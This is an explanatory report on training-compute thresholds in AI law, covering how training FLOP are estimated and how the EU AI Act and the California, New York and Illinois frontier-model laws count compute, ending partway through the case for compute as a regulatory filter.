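# Training-Compute Thresholds for AI When Models Become More Efficient or Keep Learning

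## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's methods guide to a large database of AI models, gives a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP for the 2017 transformer, from which today's language models descend. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly five million times as many. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in training compute at roughly fourfold a year since 2010. Several laws now attach extra duties to models above a fixed total, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because legislators treat very high training compute as a sign that a model is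 very capable.

### Weights, tokens and the stages of training

A language model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Text enters the model as tokens, which are short chunks of characters from a set vocabulary. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and each token in English text averages just under four characters. To run the model, a computer turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies these by the weights in one layer after another, and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

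Training changes a model's weights. During pre-training, the long first stage, the computer predicts each next token in a huge body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reports using 15.6 trillion tokens for this stage. Post-training is all later training. Meta's team ran several rounds of it, fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Running the trained model for users is called inference.

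Post-training used to account for very little of a model's training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) made an educated guess that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, they put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget, a shift they say they would not have expected a year earlier. A pre-training figure alone therefore leaves out more of a recent model's training compute than of an older one's.

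FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures a chip's speed. People often confuse the two. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need about 53,000 such chips for a week or about a thousand for a year, and both projects would count the same under a training-compute threshold.

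### Counting from the model

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training text can estimate its training compute before the run begins. The estimate starts with the forward pass, in which the computer makes a prediction by multiplying each weight by an input and adding the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or about 2N operations per token for a model with N weights.

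Learning from the prediction requires a backward pass. The computer goes back through the layers and works out, at each one, how the error would change if each weight changed. It also works out how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result to do its own calculation. Each of these two jobs costs about as much as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations. The sum is 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text:

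C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made this estimate familiar, and it is now the standard shortcut. The derivation also covers fine-tuning and inference. If a developer freezes some of the weights during fine-tuning, the computer can skip calculating how to change them, so those weights take four operations per token instead of six. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token. A model's inference compute therefore equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, or about 47 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B.

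For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. Llama 3.1 is old, but few large models have such complete public records. Erben and colleagues compared this result with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP and found a difference of only about 6%.

Nearly all of that gap comes from attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens in a text. Attention multiplies tokens' representations by one another, and N does not capture these multiplications because they involve no weights. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives the missing term as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d the width of the model and L its number of layers. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and 126 layers. At the 8,192-token length that Meta used for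 most of the training, the term adds about 4% to the compute; at 131,072 tokens it adds about 67%. Erben and colleagues estimate that the long texts made up around 5% of the training. Mixing the two lengths in that proportion brings the total to 4.07 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed count. The short formula works well as long as most training texts are short. For training mainly on sequences of 100,000 tokens or more, Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula.

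Llama 3.1 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every weight to process every token. Many other large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and a small routing component that sends each token to only a few of them. The remaining sub-networks do no computation for that token, so N must count only the active parameters, which are those used per token.

Counting total instead of active parameters can greatly change the compute estimate. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a mixture-of-experts model called Trinity Large with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much, and wrongly put the model above a 10^25 threshold. The same list includes Qwen3-8B,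 a dense model, at 1.7 × 10^24. It has 8 billion parameters, a fiftieth of Trinity Large's total, but took more compute to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × duration × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs.

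Meta's records can also be used to check the hardware count. The Llama Team trained on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips and measured about 400 trillion FLOP/s from each, a utilisation of 41%. NVIDIA lists the chip's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of two. Meta's model card reports 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, equal to about 78 days on the full set of chips. At 400 trillion FLOP/s, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 17% above the 6ND figure. The card reports total training time, which may include post-training or repeated work as well as pre-training. In general, the hardware count includes everything the chips did, whatever the technique, but cannot easily separate one activity from another, while the 6ND formula covers only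 the stages an analyst includes in it.

The two methods agree less closely across a wider set of models than they do for Llama. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, this difference matters only for models close to one of them. A model at 4 × 10^25 is over the lower threshold by either method. But if one method put a model at 0.8 × 10^25 and the other at 1.1 × 10^25, the developer would have an obvious interest in which method counted.

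Secrecy causes more error in estimates of training compute than arithmetic does. Developers track their own computing costs closely but seldom publish them, so outsiders have to guess at the inputs. Epoch AI gives the entries in its database 90% confidence ranges. The range is a factor of three either way where the details are public or nearly so, ten where the estimate needs more assumptions, and about thirty where it is mostly guesswork. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is in the last group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports. When even hardware details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. It warns analysts to leave such figures out of any study of how compute relates to performance, because they were calculated by assuming such a relationship.

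### From operations to capability

These counts would be of little use to legislators without scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that relates the resources used in a run to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as a power of compute. Their exponent of 0.05 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. This assumes a good balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the usual term, "compute optimal", for the combination of parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Developers use these curves to plan expensive training runs. Before training its largest model, the Llama Team ran small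 experiments of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extended the fitted curve to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which suggested a model of 402 billion parameters. The team also forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This required an extra step to convert loss into a test score, because a scaling law by itself normally predicts only loss.

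Such a curve describes one way of building models. A better method shifts the whole curve, so the same result takes fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per operation; when it doubles, a developer can match the old result with half the training compute. One small gain came between Llama 2 and Llama 3, when Meta changed how it cuts text into tokens and the average English token grew from 3.17 characters to 3.94. The same passage now takes about a fifth fewer tokens, so a model of a given size can train on it with about a fifth less compute. The final FLOP total does not show this kind of saving, because two models can have identical totals even though the one with the longer tokens trained on more text.

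For a static model, the count ends when training does. Meta describes Llama 3.1 as a "static model trained on an offline dataset", meaning that its weights were final when people downloaded them. Continual learning goes on after release, and it can take two forms that affect the count very differently. A developer can keep updating the weights with new data. Each token then takes up to 6N operations, as before, and adds to the total; another trillion tokens would add about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of Llama 3.1 405B's size, or 6% of its original training compute. Alternatively, the weights can stay fixed while the system saves notes, documents or records of past work in a memory and retrieves them when they are useful. Processing the same trillion tokens then takes only forward passes, around 8 × 10^23 FLOP. All of that counts as inference, so the training total stays the same however much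 better the system becomes at its job.

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that a model comes from one finished training run whose size indicates what the model can do. Llama 3.1 405B fits that assumption about as well as any large model. It had one dominant pre-training run and a little post-training, and was then released with fixed weights. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous and multi-stage training make the idea of a discrete "training run" increasingly ambiguous, and every gain in algorithmic efficiency changes what a model trained with a given number of operations can do. The question is whether a fixed number of operations can still identify the models that need scrutiny as methods improve and models keep learning after release.

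## Which laws use compute thresholds and what they count

The European Union and three US states now have laws with a fixed compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use 10^26, which first appeared in a 2023 US executive order. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes about twenty months to grow tenfold, from the European threshold to the American one. The laws differ more in what a developer must do after crossing the threshold, and in which operations it must count, than in the threshold itself.

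### The European presumption at 10^25

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to systemic-risk models, meaning those with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, which is the company or other body that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, can contest this presumption.

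*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, which means a notification can arrive before the model exists. According to the Commission, the provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

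When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission decides. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not let a provider escape classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Act requires those anyway. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, since the Commission's standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises as the best models improve. In judging this argument, the Commission considers benchmark scores and how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. Because that threshold stays fixed as the best models improve, more models above it will have a plausible case for exemption, and the Commission will have to decide each one individually.

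The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in Annex XIII. *Recital 111* gives examples of these criteria, such as the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation is slower than the automatic status given to models above 10^25, because the provider of a smaller model has no extra duties until the Commission has examined the model and informed the provider of its decision.

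The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it must amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission can add benchmarks and revise the Annex XIII criteria in the same way. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but in April Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

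The 2026 reform of the Act did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in Article 51 of the consolidated text of 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, to 8 July. The regulation postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

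Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider that fails to notify can also be fined. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

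So far the European Commission has relied on discussion. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about recent safety incidents. It also covers an open letter from three civil-society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute.

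### Which operations count in the EU

Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, guides interpretation but creates no duties. It defines cumulative compute as including any work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", for example pre-training, fine-tuning or producing synthetic data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are much more detailed. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

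As a general rule, providers must count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes every operation that updates the weights and the forward passes used to generate training data, even data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it builds a model from existing weights, it also counts the compute used to produce those weights.

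The exclusions are just as specific. Providers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
- experiments whose only product is what the staff learnt from them;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory.

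A hardware-based count includes repeated calculations but the 6ND formula does not, so a provider using the hardware method can subtract them. The exclusion for experiments matters more to the question of efficiency, because a developer may use a lot of compute to find a better training method, count none of it, and then report a lower total for the model it trains with that method.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, is treated similarly. The compute used to train the parent model does not count towards the new one. Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small model on it takes about 4.8 × 10^22. The company counts both, for a total of about 8.6 × 10^23, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train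 the parent. If the company published the text, the compute used to generate it would not count either, and the total would fall to 4.8 × 10^22.

Providers may estimate compute from either the hardware or the model, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. They count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A provider whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 0.95 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and still be within the 30% margin. That margin is smaller than the average gap Erben and colleagues found between the two methods.

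Under the guidelines, the count covers a model's whole lifecycle, which starts with its large pre-training run and includes anything the provider later does to develop the model, before or after release. A provider whose first estimate falls below 10^25 must keep tracking compute and notify the Commission if the total exceeds that threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which refers only to work "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release does not count towards the presumption. Excluding that training would make little difference for a model with fixed weights, but could make a large difference for one that never stops training.

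### The lower European line and the one-third rule

The guidelines add a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for what counts as a general-purpose AI model. A model meets the criterion if its training compute exceeds that figure and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider then has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical of a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. One of its examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a training compute of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

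This criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model if it can only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech, while a model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The count is narrower than the one for systemic risk, because it includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. A developer that generates private training data may therefore have two totals for the same model, one to compare with 10^23 FLOP and a larger one to compare with 10^25 FLOP.

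Under another rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about 20% of its compute budget, which is a quarter of the compute spent before it. If an outside company had done that work, it would have turned a text predictor into a reasoning model without becoming a provider.

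Many companies cannot apply the rule directly because the original developer has not published its compute and they cannot estimate it. They instead use a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 if it is not. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the first figure corresponds to about 1.4 trillion tokens. A company that knows Meta's total can use nearly four times as much compute before becoming a provider as one modifying a similar model whose total is unknown. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. For other models, its duties cover only the modification.

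### The revoked US order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first US measure to use a training-compute threshold. It directed the Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a placeholder that Commerce was to replace with its own technical conditions, which it would update regularly.

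The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The AI Act and the California and Illinois laws have no equivalent. The two state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they exclude specialised biology models of any size.

The order's third trigger required companies to report any computing cluster housed in a single data centre with internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Unlike the other two figures, this is a speed, and it applied whether or not anyone was training a model. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach it at their 16-bit peak. At the 41% utilisation that Meta achieved, such a cluster would take about four weeks to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January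 2025, before Commerce had issued a final reporting rule.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the order's main compute threshold but attaches different duties to it. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It provides no procedure for a developer to argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the state has no power to designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model.

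The law requires any frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk. A *large* frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A start-up below the revenue threshold that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have to publish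 little more than a description of it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU's Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service for customers.

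SB 53 defines training compute more broadly than the EU recital in one respect, because it sets no cut-off at release. The total covers the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material change that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". If a developer released a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and later used 2 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning, the result would be a frontier model. The statute has no rules on synthetic data, distillation or failed experiments, and no guidance comparable to the Commission's on how to estimate the total.

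The wording is less clear about companies that fine-tune other people's models. "A preceding foundation model" need not be the company's own, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a very large open model seems to count as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". This most naturally means that a company must use the 10^26 operations itself, and that a small firm fine-tuning such a model would have no duties under the law. California has no equivalent of the one-third rule to settle the question.

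Only the legislature can change the numbers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three considerations favour compute over measures that depend on testing a finished model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers changed an earlier version of the bill by removing a power for the Attorney General to adjust a definition by regulation, dropping foundation models below the compute threshold, and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The legislature stated in the final text that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier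 may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### New York and Illinois

New York started from a different definition. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, defined a frontier model by both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026, and IAPP's *The new frontier* says it brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

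Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the bill's first chamber, has the same 10^26 figure, $500 million revenue test and sentence on fine-tuning and later modifications as SB 53.

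The main addition is a yearly audit of large frontier developers by an independent third party, a requirement that California considered and dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first of its kind in the US. Under the engrossed text, audits start in January 2028 and auditors get access to unredacted documents. They check whether the developer complies with its framework and reporting duties. This could reveal a wrong compute figure, although the text does not require auditors to recalculate one. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has no separate yearly review of the definitions, but from 2029 a state agency must publish an annual report on incidents, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

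The three states therefore use the same number and very similar wording, which a draft federal bill of June 2026 would extend nationwide, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. In the table below, "no specific rule" means the answer depends on how a regulator or court interprets the word "trained".

| Law | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Training after release | Inference |
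|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines (10^25) | Counts. An outside company becomes a provider above one-third of the original compute. | The new model's training counts, as does generating private training data. The parent's training does not. | Counts under the guidelines if the provider does it. Recital 111 covers only work "prior to deployment". | Serving users does not count. Generating private training data does. |
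| US Executive Order 14110 (10^26; revoked) | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| California SB 53 (10^26) | Counts, including reinforcement learning | No specific rule | Counts if it is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or another material modification | Serving users does not count. No specific rule on generating training data. |
| New York RAISE Act (10^26) | Follows California since the 2026 amendment | The 2025 text covered distilled models above $5 million. The amendment moved the definitions towards California's. | Follows California | Follows California |
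| Illinois SB 315 (10^26) | Same wording as California | No specific rule | Same wording as California | Same as California |

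## The case for training compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that training compute is the best available way to decide, early and cheaply, which few models deserve a close look. They do not claim that it measures how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler made this argument in 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, developed its legal side, and Erben and colleagues adapted it to the EU's AI Act in 2025. Lennart Heim co-wrote all three works, so they show one position developing over time more than three independent judgements.

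### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish compute thresholds from risk and capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI equivalent might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably.

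A capability threshold is a specific ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that requires a developer to add safeguards or stop. Testing for an ability is easier than estimating risk, although the resulting harm also depends on who can use the model and how well society has prepared. A compute threshold applies earlier and only identifies the models that need this testing. Koessler and colleagues reject using compute thresholds to decide whether a developer may proceed with a risky activity.

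Heim and Koessler add that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties based on it should be. A compute figure can justify making a developer notify the regulator, test the model and report the results. It can also justify a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, if the developer can drop those precautions when tests show that they are unnecessary. Most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring, for instance, depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems can arise with a model of any size.

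Other laws work the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, even though a large audience does not prove that a platform is harmful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure.

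California's SB 53 fits this rule fairly well, because most of its duties concern publishing and reporting. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks. Heim and Koessler argued that the Act's codes of practice should make the required safeguards depend on evaluation results.

### Why training compute

The argument starts from the premise that more training compute lowers a model's loss, which usually improves its abilities, and that greater abilities usually create more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

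Some abilities also appear abruptly. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, then scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to scoring methods that give no credit for nearly correct answers, but being nearly right often has no value in practice, as when a self-driving car almost avoids a crash. Supporters think this unpredictability strengthens the case for a compute threshold, because regulators need a trigger that works even if nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do.

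Another advantage is that a developer can calculate training compute from its plans before training starts, while a capability test needs a model to test. Erben and colleagues think developers would typically know one to three weeks before the main pre-training run that a model will cross the threshold. That leaves time to secure the computers against theft of the weights, a risk that exists before any customer uses the model.

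Outsiders could also check the figure. Cloud companies bill customers for chip time, so they have records that could confirm a developer's total without revealing its data or code. Regulators could compare the hardware-based estimate with the one based on parameters and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

So far, independent checks on reported compute are mostly a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it compared all rely on self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical check. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that checks through cloud companies are less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely tied. Compute is still easier to check than capability, because verifying a capability claim may require access to the model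 and there is no standard test.

Finally, training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they called optimistic, and left out the cost of staff and experiments. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved on Llama 3.1, the same hourly price gives about $12.5 million and $125 million. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours compute because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

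Falling prices weaken this protection. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of a run of a given size to a tenth in seven years. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27. He objects more to the number than to the use of compute. A compute threshold spares small developers only while they cannot afford to cross it, whereas SB 53's revenue test protects them from the heavier duties directly.

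Heim and Koessler graded other measures on the same properties, and some of their grades are below. They describe the ranking as a first pass, and it reflects their judgement rather than measurements.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Known before training | Verifiable from outside | Correlation with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes | High | High |
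| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

The parameter count comes closest to training compute, but it can be very misleading for mixture-of-experts models such as Trinity Large. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms by counting the operations an older method would have needed to match the model's performance. Heim and Koessler consider it promising but advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers have not agreed on which performance to compare and outsiders may lack the information to check the result. The other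 measures that track risk better are either unavailable before training or hard to estimate.

### Why a filter can make mistakes

A compute threshold will inevitably produce false positives, which are models above it that turn out to pose little risk. The developer of each one has to do some testing and paperwork, but if these duties are provisional, they end once the tests show that the model is harmless.

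False negatives, dangerous models below the threshold, are more serious. Supporters accept that a compute threshold will miss some specialised models. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues mention MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Supporters leave models like this to other rules because they may need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

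For general-purpose models, the argument is that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs. Smaller models acquire them later, as methods improve, and by then developers and regulators have had time to study the abilities and prepare defences. The threshold therefore only has to catch the first models with a dangerous ability, which requires much less than predicting what a given number of operations can produce. The argument assumes that the largest runs keep producing the most capable models, and that someone keeps adjusting the threshold as the frontier moves. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

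They also say that classification "does not need to be perfect", because the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers can also contest the presumption, so the AI Act has procedures for correcting both wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions. California's SB 53 has neither procedure, so this part of the defence does not apply to it.

Even in the EU, false positives take up officials' time. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. A filter that let through hundreds of models would leave much of the sorting to the regulator, which is one reason they proposed raising the threshold to 10^26.

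### What the supporters concede

Supporters agree that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler called this natural progress, not evasion, because a developer cannot simply decide to use less compute and keep the same abilities. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. A year later, however, Erben and colleagues wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, and that measuring efficiency gains at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive. Regulators might therefore learn that a threshold is out of date only after it has missed a model it was meant to catch.

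The position on post-training changed even more. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning added little compute. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14%. They knew that post-training methods could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, but doubted that these methods would let a model skip several generations.

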